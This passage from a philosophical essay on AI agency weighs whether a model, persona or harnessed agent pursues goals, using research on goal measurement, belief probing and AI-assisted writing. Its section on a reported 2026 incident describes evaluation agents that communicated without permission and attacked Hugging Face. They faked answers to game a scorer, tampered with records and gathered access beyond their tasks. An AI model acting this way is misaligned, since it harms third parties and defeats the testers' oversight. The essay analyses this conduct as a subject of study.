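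Ana could try this on her program by asking for the lowest offer it would have accepted. It might answer 50 euros, and then 30 when she regenerated the answer, which would suggest that it had never set a minimum. But Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden note, and a harness makes this easy. If the program's notes had included "accept 35 or more" before the offer arrived, it would have had a fixed minimum to act on.

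Shanahan and colleagues deny that a hidden agent uses the characters for its own purposes, and say it is "role-play all the way down". But they were writing mainly about models not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and they allow that such training might blur the line between the model and its characters.

Later research suggests that some characters are more than passing roles. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 parts, from analyst to ghost, and compared the networks' internal activity. The activity varied most along a range from parts that resemble the trained assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to parts such as ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation that had led one of these models to present itself as conscious. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted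 the stored states from its earlier replies towards the assistant, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This preliminary result suggests that a persona persists through the model's internal states as well as through the transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such personas from shallower roles. The helpful assistant, asked to play Voldemort, still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed deeply enough into the part no longer refuses them. They propose two ways a persona could be a mind. Each stretch of conversation with it could be a separate mind, or all such stretches in the same model could belong to one mind.

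Both proposals have trouble with Ana's refund. If every appearance of the assistant belongs to one mind, that mind negotiates for Ana in one conversation and against her in another, which was also the problem with treating the weights as the agent. If each stretch is a separate agent, a change of character creates a new agent that already has access to everything its predecessor worked out. We don't usually think a change of character makes someone a new person. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his head, but he kept his memories and most people think he was still the same man.

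A persona may be more like a personality than a person. Ana and her brother could be equally stubborn without being one agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) similarly objects that finding an internal state that controls a trait such as sycophancy does not show where one mind ends and another begins.

Asking the chatbot what it is would not settle which thing the agent is. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), the "I" in its output could refer to a model, a service, a character, a session or a conversational role. Shanahan and colleagues note that a character acting out a fear of death might try to save its servers, the process serving all users, or only the current conversation. Developers can also influence the answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to identify with their weights, a single instance, their model family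 or a goal, to test whether this changes their behaviour. A model that says it is its weights may therefore be saying only what it was trained to say.

### Is an enacted goal a real one?

If the model only enacted a character that wanted the refund, it may seem that nothing really wanted it. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between playing something that acts for itself and really acting for oneself starts to look "a little moot" once a system can use email or a bank account.

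Having real effects doesn't make a goal real, though. If someone loads a stage gun by mistake, the actor who fires it can kill someone without wanting to. We know the actor didn't want this because the actor has other aims, such as giving a good performance and getting home safely. Those aims explain why the actor stops when the fire alarm rings, even if the character would have kept shooting.

But on the role-play account, the model has no aims of its own, so the comparison with an actor fails, as Shevlin's criticism implied. If Ana's program looks for the receipt, writes to the provider and changes its approach after a refusal, only the character's goal explains these steps. An interpretationist should say that a goal that reliably guides the tool calls is real, even if it began as part of a role.

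"Reliably" matters here because a conversation can lead a model to play a different part, so the enacted goal might vanish if the provider's emails set a different scene. Suppose the provider's desk wrote as though Ana had already agreed to half, and the program began to play a satisfied customer. Its pursuit of the refund would then look like a response to the tone of the text. People also give in to pressure, but Ana would probably remember that she had wanted 80 euros. The more easily a change of scene can erase an enacted goal, the less that goal resembles a human one.

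### The model with its harness

The model with its harness is the most natural candidate for what acted overnight, because only this system can send an email. It also keeps the same instruction when the servers, the conversation or even the model change. Much of what distinguishes Ana's program from another customer's is also in the harness.

Stored notes don't guarantee a stable agent, however. Perrier and Bennett (2026) point out in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that a note can guide a decision only if it is in the model's input at the time of the decision. Suppose Ana had added "don't take less than 60 euros" and the harness had saved it. When the offer arrives, a search of the notes brings up the complaint and the receipt but not the limit, so the program accepts 40 euros. If Ana asks about her limit the next morning, another search finds it, and the program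 states it correctly.

Perrier and Bennett use two scores to describe the difference. They divide the system's history into short periods and list the ingredients of its identity, such as its role, goal and constraints.

- Weak persistence is the share of periods in which every ingredient is active at some step.
- Strong persistence is the share of periods in which all the ingredients are active at the same step.

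Strong persistence can never exceed weak persistence, because ingredients that are active together are each active at some step. But it can be far lower. If Ana's goal is active only at even-numbered steps and her limit only at odd-numbered ones, every period of two steps contains both, so weak persistence is 1. The two are never active together, so strong persistence is 0. The program could answer every question about its goal and limit correctly without ever using both in the same decision.

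Perrier and Bennett prove that the problem can occur, but leave measuring its frequency to future work. A harness could avoid Ana's problem by putting her limit in every prompt, although the model might still ignore it. People have a similar problem when they remember a promise only after breaking it. But if a system's goal and limits are rarely both present when it makes a decision, it is hard to say that one lasting agent holds them both.

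### History, repertoire and environment

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a definition that favours the model with its harness. They want a threshold that humans and higher animals meet, but that doesn't require life or consciousness. For them, an agent is a system that things can be "up to", and three factors always influence what it does:

- its accessible history, which is what this individual has learned and achieved;
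- its adaptive repertoire, the set of ways it can act, which it can extend or use differently;
- its external environment.

What the agent does changes all three in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open other things.

In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents. One system they examined, Coscientist, could plan and run real chemistry experiments, but it had four fixed tools and started afresh after each experiment. In another, a simulated town called Smallville, the characters remembered past events and changed their plans, for example when someone invited them to a party, but they could act only inside the simulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that a system combining the strengths of both could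 qualify as an agent, and that one might exist by the time their paper appeared.

AI agents of 2026 combine much of this. A Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, continues between conversations and acts through its user's real accounts. If it keeps notes on what worked with Ana's provider and uses them in the next dispute, it has an accessible history. If it writes and saves a small program for comparing tariffs, it has extended its repertoire. When it looks for useful things to do and finds that her bill has gone up, it can take on a goal she never gave it, finding a better deal.

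Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil explicitly allow an agent's designer to set its first goals, and the monkey's new goal also grew out of one it already had, the search for food. So this goal could count even if it only serves the older goal of being useful, which OpenAI supplied. A stronger objection is that they want an agent's actions to be authentic, and they complained that people prescribe what chatbots learn and how. Developers still set many of those limits. Even so, an AI agent that learns from its own record and changes what it can do seems to meet their threshold. The weights alone don't meet it, and Ana's overnight program does only if its notes and new methods last beyond the one dispute.

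### Are the notes part of the model's mind?

The notes might instead be part of the model, as Otto's notebook is part of Otto. The agent would then be the model, extended to include its files.

Smart and colleagues examined this possibility with Digital Andy, their chatbot that answers questions from Andy Clark's writings. They divided 58 of his publications into passages and turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, an app converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and pastes them into the prompt. Digital Andy correctly answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched by paragraph. When the app searched by longer sections, it missed the passage, and the chatbot lacked the information that Clark had a cat.

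The model could answer some questions about Clark fairly well without the passages, presumably because his work was in its training text. Smart and colleagues didn't think this ruled out extension. Inga could use a notebook even if she also remembered the address, and extension depends on whether the notebook guides her when she uses it.

The more serious problem was that the model in Digital Andy doesn't start the process and never requests anything. The app receives the question, finds the passages, calls the model and displays the reply. One could as easily call the model part of the app's extended processing as the reverse. Smart and colleagues therefore concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system.

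The problem doesn't arise when a model starts its own searches, as the one in Ana's program did overnight. When the model requests notes, its case is much closer to Otto's. Notes that the harness loads automatically are more like Digital Andy's passages. Adams and Aizawa could object, as they did about the pencil, that consulting a store doesn't make the store part of whatever consults it.

If the agent is a model extended into its notes, then replacing the model produces a new agent, even if the new model receives the old notes. If the agent is the whole system, it remains the same agent with a new part. Ana would probably prefer to say that her assistant had been upgraded, but if the new model bargained very differently, she might start to wonder whether it was still the same assistant.

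### How the choice changes each verdict

The tool view is most convincing when applied to the weights, which run only when something calls them and have no particular goal until someone supplies one. It is least convincing when applied to the model with its harness, which can start its own runs and send messages that Ana never reads. So a defender of the view who means the weights and a critic who means a Dot may be talking about different things.

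The enactivists' objections apply most clearly to the weights, and only a little less to a harness that saves its results. They apply less clearly to the persona. In Beckmann and Butlin's experiment, the persona's earlier replies helped to keep it going, somewhat as playing the piano maintains the habit of playing. An enactivist can answer that one pattern repeating itself isn't a network of processes that sustain one another.

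If part of the software belongs to Ana's own mind, the best candidates are still the sentence completer's running computation and the notes of facts she supplied. A persona that addresses her as another person would be an odd part of her. Joint action needs a partner, and a single conversation could be Ana's partner for an evening. But only something with lasting notes could keep an agreement to wake her before accepting less than 80 euros. If the weights were her partner, they might also be her opponent's partner, since both people could be using the same model.

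Interpretationists who think the model itself can be an agent should choose whichever entity makes behaviour easiest to predict. Goldstein and Lederman favour individual conversations, to which they attribute the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin think personas would give better predictions when a conversation changes character. For a dispute that lasts weeks, the model with its harness seems the better choice, because its notes explain why Thursday's message follows up on Monday's.

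Butlin requires an agent to have a history of learning from consequences, but the part that learned may not be the whole system that acts. Reinforcement learning changed the weights, while the system that accepted the offer also includes a harness and Ana's notes, which may have had no part in that training. In an animal, the same body learns and acts. Butlin could say that the system inherits its history from its weights, but then its agency depends on a part that thousands of other systems also contain.

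Representationalists have a different problem with the hours between emails. While the network runs, it may have an internal state that represents Ana's refund and guides the next message. When it stops, only the notes remain. If the system still wants the refund while it waits for the provider to reply, then a sentence in those notes must be able to serve as a desire, much as Otto's notebook was supposed to serve as a belief. Someone who rejects that claim about Otto should say that the system wanted the refund only while the network was running.

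## What behaviour shows about a model's goals

The four messages in Ana's outbox the next morning show that the program asked for 80 euros, kept writing and accepted 40. They don't show whether it was trying to get the refund or close the case, or had no goal. To find out, someone would have to rerun the exchange with something changed and see whether the program acted differently.

### Would it choose differently?

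*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, provided it could learn of the change. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay where it was if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it steps right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it steps left, 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, stepping left gives the 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the ice will then step left,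 while a clockwork mouse built to step right will still step right.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process passes the test, but the finished system usually fails because it keeps doing what it learned until someone retrains it.

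Ana's program doesn't necessarily fail too just because its weights are fixed, since a language model can respond to news without retraining. Suppose the provider announces that a mistake has swapped the functions of the "accept" and "refuse" buttons on its complaints page. A program pursuing the refund would read this and press the other button. A strict critic could object that the weights still contain one fixed rule for turning text into output that covers both cases. But Ana is clearly an agent, and a complete description of her dispositions would cover both cases too.

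Pressing the other button would show that the program's choice depended on the result, but not that the program had a goal apart from Ana's, because carrying out her instruction also requires pressing that button.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among n options, it is:

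MEG = max over q of E[log q(choice)] − log(1/n)

Here q is a prediction of what the system will choose, given what it can observe, and E is the average over what it actually chooses. Each allowed q must be based on the supposed goal and some level of skill at reaching it, and must otherwise be as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the term "maximum entropy". If the system makes several choices, the measure adds up their contributions.

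Take a mouse that can go towards the cheese or away from it, and goes towards it nine times in ten. The best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.9, so the score is:

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
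|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

In the last row, a mouse that avoids the cheese nine times in ten gets the same score as one that seeks it nine times in ten, because the measure depends on how predictable the behaviour is, regardless of its direction. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system's success was not an accident. In one experiment, an ideal player had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the player's score for that goal fell, because more ways of moving would now reach it. So if Ana's provider pays half to anyone who writes twice, we learn little about the program when it gets half.

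A high score also doesn't show whose goal it is. Suppose half of the program's users tell it to accept credit, the other half tell it to refuse, and it obeys nine times in ten. It scores 0 for the goal of accepting credit, since that goal predicts its choices no better than chance. It scores 0.37 for the goal of doing what the user says. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction when measuring systems that take instructions. But the formula uses only the program's choices, so it can't distinguish a program that has its own standing aim of serving its users from one that has no aim and only carries out theirs.

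Only cases in which the user's goal and the model's suspected goal require different choices can provide evidence of which one the model is pursuing. If a program that negotiates settlements tended to accept early offers even from users who had told it to hold out for months, the goal of closing the case, which no user had given it, would predict its behaviour better than the users' instructions did.

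### Which goal, exactly?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that such tests can ever identify a goal objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Someone who wins a tennis match may have wanted to win, or to win within the hour. An experimenter can always add a little more detail to the description of a goal and still fit the same behaviour. They conclude that a score measures how well the experimenter's model fits the system, and so isn't an objective property of the system.

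Rajcic and Søgaard raise another difficulty with an example of two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away, the other has to work out whether the first has lost the scent or is bluffing, and its answer depends on what it thinks the first mouse expects. They argue that measuring goal-directedness soon becomes computationally intractable in such cases. Ana's program was in such a case because it was bargaining. Turning down a first offer could mean that it wanted more money, or it could be a bluff by a program that would have accepted any offer.

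The problem about detail is real, but it applies to people too. Nobody can say exactly how much Ana cared about the money and how much about not being cheated, but it is still a fact that she wanted a refund. An experiment can rule out a particular rival description, though not every one. To learn whether the program pursues more than its users' goals, researchers need to test only a few other goals, such as closing cases, pleasing the user or getting a high rating.

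### Half-hearted models and useless keys

A system can fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities for a goal it has been given, and measure it as:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

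In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure it any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well the model could estimate a single block's height, and used the result to calculate how tall its towers should be. Two random blocks come to 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17 centimetres and its towers average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so it scores 0.75.

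They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task or on a longer one that combined measuring, planning and building, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then took only one per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

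These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures too little might be lazy, loosely speaking, or it might be pursuing brevity, which the user never asked for. A perfect score would have been consistent with the model being purely the user's instrument, so the shortfall is a better place to look for goals that came from somewhere else.

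Not every departure from an instruction reveals a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, though it was now useless. In grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key about two times in three. The researchers suspect it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

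The model's tendency to go towards the key didn't come from the user, but it looks more like a habit than a goal, as when a driver turns towards the office on a Saturday. Nothing suggests that the model would have gone out of its way to get keys, or looked for another if someone had taken the first away.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal states. The reconstructed map was blurry, and on average about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. When it made those moves, the model may have been heading for where its map placed the goal. An observer who saw only the moves would have attributed these errors to weak pursuit of the goal. The map explanation is tentative, because simple changes to the internal states did not reliably change the moves.

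### Beliefs that guide answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues had more success in changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal states. They were testing for one possible indicator of consciousness, agency guided by beliefs that the system forms and monitors. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

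In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions along with misleading statements, such as that Fiat made a car actually made by Nissan. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a second run of the same model, had that run put them into words, and counted how often the true and false answers came up. They scored the difference between the two counts on a scale from 1, if only the true answer appeared, to −1, if only the false one did. Over 300 factual questions, Gemma's median score was 0.45 without a misleading statement and −0.35 with one. A false claim lowered the score more when it came from an encyclopedia (−0.40) than when it came from an anonymous Reddit post (−0.22).

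To show that these states affect the answer, they strengthened the state for the answer the model had not chosen. This moved the odds towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, where chance would give 50. This is limited evidence, because the odds can shift without changing the answer. When the models estimated the strength of their own states, they were right 34 to 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33.

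These results support the view that something inside a model responds to evidence and helps determine what the model does. It is less clear whether that something is belief. Gemma scored −0.49 when Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told it to treat the user's word as authoritative, and −0.01 when they told it to trust its own knowledge. A person who had to answer as if Fiat made the car would also have Fiat in mind, without believing that Fiat made it. The measure may therefore track the prominent answer, which is not always the one the model takes to be true.

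The study provides even less evidence about goals. It treats language models as agents from the start and counts the final answer as the action. But answering a question because someone asked it doesn't show that a model has a goal of its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, in closed environments, and the AI agents did far more than anyone had asked of them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission. Of these, 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and a minority declined to join.

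According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents found a way to fake the answers within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept them. They expected it to check how they had got their answers, but the scorer in OpenAI's version of the test did not, so the attack did not raise their scores.

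This behaviour is good evidence of goal pursuit, partly because the agents kept working when they already had what they needed for full marks. Their continued efforts make sense only if we attribute to them the aim of having their answers accepted and a false belief about what acceptance required. An interpretationist would consider this very clear evidence of a goal. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a further test, in which the agents are told that the scorer looks only at the answers, to see whether they stop.

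An essay in Social Europe argues that the incident shows a complete lack of real agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate one's own goals. On this reading, the agents never questioned absurd assignments and broke out of their environment only to carry them out better. The essay compares them to Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up all the matter on Earth to do it. Such a machine would be extremely dangerous, but on the essay's view it would still be an instrument.

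OpenAI's account supports a different reading. It describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" and calls the agents' behaviour misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The testers wanted to find out what the models could do, and an agent that faked its answers and tampered with the record of how it got them was working against that purpose. If a salesman invents customers to meet his target, we don't say that he was especially devoted to his employer's goal. The agents likewise pursued a score, most likely because earlier training had rewarded high scores, including some that models had got by cheating.

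OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working out what would help with their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. This counts against the essay's claim that the agents focused only on the tasks humans had assigned. Still, the agents got these new aims from one another, and access is useful for almost any task. The evidence would be stronger if they had kept working for the group after learning that their own answers had already passed.

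So the incident makes it hard to argue that AI agents only carry out their users' goals. It doesn't show that they originate goals in the essay's demanding sense, since an aim that came from a developer's scoring also came from outside the agent. Whether that matters depends on the enactivists' dispute about where an agent's goals may come from, which more detail about the attack wouldn't resolve.

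### Refusing on one's own values

The essay's test for real agency is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. Fernandez Macias (2026) uses the same test in *Can machines replace human workers?* to distinguish real from simulated agency, holding that a system with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can.

The test has some appeal because it distinguishes Ana's brother, who might refuse to write a letter he knew was dishonest, from a pencil, which can't refuse anything. It also allows for people who obey terrible orders. The author says that the ability to refuse is what matters, and that a person who complies has to overcome something, such as a scruple or discomfort, whereas the AI agents had nothing to overcome.

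But then the agents' compliance proves very little, because people who could have refused also comply. The evidence has to show that the agents couldn't refuse, but the essay reports that some did, calling the attack unethical and outside the scope of their task. It argues that these refusals suggest random variation rather than a principled position, because the same models joined the attack in other runs.

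The agents at Hugging Face may have been responding to reasons even though some joined and some did not. They had different tasks and had read different messages, so they weren't all facing the same choice. A model can also respond to a reason without doing so every time. Suppose researchers put a model in this situation 100 times without the target's permission and 100 times with it. If it refused 5 times in each set, the refusals would look like noise. If it refused 30 times without permission and never with it, the refusals would depend on the lack of permission, even though the model went along in most of the runs. We can't tell which pattern fits the agents at Hugging Face just from knowing that some joined and some did not.

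The test is too easy to pass in one way, because chatbots refuse requests every day, such as those for help building a weapon. The author would presumably answer that these refusals express the developer's values. That may be right, but then we have to know whether a system's values are its own before we can apply the test, and the test was supposed to help us find that out.

In another way, the test is too hard. The essay says that real agents would have tried to break out to be free, which assumes that every agent wants freedom, as most people would. A sheepdog doesn't seem less of an agent because it would rather herd sheep than run away. An agent with its own values might care about being useful or solving puzzles, and would then have no reason to refuse the tasks. Many people have spent years on problems that turned out to be impossible.

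### Signs that training would produce anyway

The agents' own words are uncertain evidence of their goals. Some wrote that they were "sacrificing" themselves when they ended their own runs to help the others, and some wrote that they objected to the attack on ethical grounds. Shevlin's doubt about models' reports of their own wishes applies here, because people in the training text also make sacrifices and protest against orders, and the agents may be imitating them.

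How strongly a behaviour suggests that a system has goals of its own depends on how much more likely the behaviour is if the system has such goals than if it doesn't. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model with real scruples would write "this is unethical" in 90 per cent of relevant situations, and a model that only imitates scruples would write it in 80 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after reading the words, raise the probability of real scruples from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. Better imitation brings the two rates closer together, so the same words become weaker evidence as models improve.

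For this reason, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measure models' internal states rather than rely on what models say about themselves. This helps rule out that a model is only repeating words, but it is less useful for ruling out that the model is imitating someone who has goals. To continue a story about a stubborn woman who wants her money back, a network may need internal states that track what she wants and believes. Finding those states would show that the network represents someone's goal, but not that the goal guides what the system does when it is no longer telling a story.

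A model's actions aren't automatically better evidence of its goals than its words. An AI agent acts by producing text that the harness carries out, and it could be imitating the many people in human writing who cheat on tests and cover their tracks. Changes in behaviour during training can help show whether a model is only imitating. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environments became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible. Imitation doesn't by itself explain the increase, which suggests that the model was also learning which actions led to reward. Butlin regards this kind of learning as the mark of an agent. Tests in which actions have unfamiliar effects, such as two buttons whose functions have been swapped, can also help rule out imitation if nothing in the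 training text shows what to do.

Training can also hide signs of agency, for example if a developer trains a model to say that it has no wishes. The Social Europe essay overlooks this. It attributes the agents' talk of sacrifice to how developers designed them, but treats their obedience as proof that they have no goals of their own. Developers also train models to obey, so the agents' obedience is poor evidence against agency if training makes their refusals poor evidence for it.

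## Control and responsibility when people delegate to models

If Ana tells her internet provider that she never agreed to 40 euros, it can point out that the acceptance came from her address. She can answer that a program sent it while she was asleep. Even if that is true, she may still be bound by the deal, because how much she controlled the outcome is a separate question from whether she is responsible for it. Researchers have studied control by watching people write with models and delegate to them, while courts and legislators have begun to deal with responsibility.

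### Writers who felt in control

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had a sentence completer like the one in Ana's email program. The completer ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. People with a completer were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue for the side it was set up to support.

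Haste explains only part of this effect, which was largest among people who finished quickly but still clear among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the completer. Yet in a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable completer said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. Even among people who disagreed with the completer, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were one-sided.

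GPT-3 is obsolete, but a more recent study had a similar result. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* covers two experiments, described by researchers in March 2026, in which over 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favored, including people who accepted none of them. A disclaimer that AI can make mistakes did not prevent this shift.

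The model influenced even the people who accepted none of its text, which fits poorly with the tool view's assumption that a model's output matters only once someone takes it up. Those people still did their own thinking, as a reader does when a newspaper column changes their mind. Their case gives little support to the combined-system views either. Midtended cognition requires the writer to adopt some of the model's contributions, and these people adopted no text. The experiment therefore gives no reason to say that the model did more than influence their thinking from outside.

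The experiments also don't show that the model was pursuing an aim of its own. Jakesch and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-3's suggestions followed the writer's view when the writer argued firmly against the hidden instruction, so they had the software repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. The researchers were steering the writing, as Ana's provider would be if it paid her email company to make complaints milder. Writing can therefore be steered by someone other than the user without the model having an aim of its own.

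Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked more closely at how the influence works. Nineteen people wrote with a similar GPT-3 autocomplete tool, then watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking. Typically, they paused to work out the next sentence, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they began judging it instead. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one of them said. "I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because "they weren't wrong". The participants still felt in control because they could always reject or change the text.

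They did have a veto, but a veto gives only limited control. A newspaper editor can turn down any article, yet the reporters who propose the stories largely determine what the paper covers. With the completer switched on, people went from writing the text, as a reporter does, to approving it, as an editor does. An editor has to answer for an article she approves even though she didn't write it, and Ana seems to be in the same position if most of her letter comes from the completer's grey suggestions. Mor Naaman, who worked on all these studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

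Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw about a topic, such as mental health, the more they tended to write about it, and not just because they accepted those suggestions. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because the suggestions continue what the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about mental health will see suggestions about mental health.

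### Checking less, and signing anyway

On the standard account of action, a person is in control when her purpose keeps guiding what happens. She can lose that control if she stops checking. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) compared students who revised essays with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist. The students with ChatGPT organised their revising around exchanges with it, while the human expert more often got students to move between working out what the task required and evaluating what they had written.

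*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) describes a randomised study in which the ChatGPT group wrote essays of similar quality to the expert's group but monitored and regulated their own work much less. The paper's own survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates seems to point the other way, since students who used AI more also rated their critical thinking more highly. But the survey measured everything at a single point in time and relied on students' ratings of themselves, and a student who has stopped checking her reasoning may also judge it poorly.

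The result creates a tension for the extended view. The student who checks least comes closest to meeting Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement, but she also does the least to guide the essay. She guides it only if the model's own checking counts as hers.

People who receive a finished text, as Ana did on her second evening, seem to know that they didn't write it. In two studies with 30 and 96 participants, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had GPT-3 write personalised texts, such as a postcard from New York. Participants generally didn't consider themselves the authors, but they often presented the text as theirs without crediting the AI. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. When they believed that the ghostwriter was human, they were more likely to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, and there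 was a larger mismatch between who they felt owned the text and who they named as its author.

Signing such a text is not necessarily dishonest. The name on a postcard identifies who is sending greetings, and a minister who reads out a speechwriter's words still makes the promises in them. Ana's name on the chatbot's letter likewise identifies who is complaining and who may go to the regulator, but not who composed the threat.

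These were small studies with an early model, and people may feel differently now that they use chatbots every day. Still, the studies and interviews together suggest that feeling like an author is a poor guide to who shaped the text. People who typed most of the words felt in charge even when suggestions had changed the direction of their writing, and people who had requested and approved a text felt that it wasn't theirs.

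### Asking for a result without saying how

Ana's overnight instruction gave a goal but no method. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do when they can delegate this way. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three ways to instruct a machine to report them.

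| How the reports were made | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to say so explicitly. The machines in the study were very simple programs, so the result is about people and doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2025.

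A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" has a weak excuse if she says the machine decided how to get the money. She wanted the extra money, expected the dial to produce it, and got it in roughly the way one would expect. In a separate check on the training data, most people correctly predicted what the machine would do with each set of examples. By Davidson's standard, many of these participants cheated on purpose through a machine, although they never told it to lie. Ana's instruction was just as vague, but she neither expected nor wanted a settlement at half. So a vague instruction doesn't by itself show that someone gave up control, and we also have to know what that person foresaw and hoped for.

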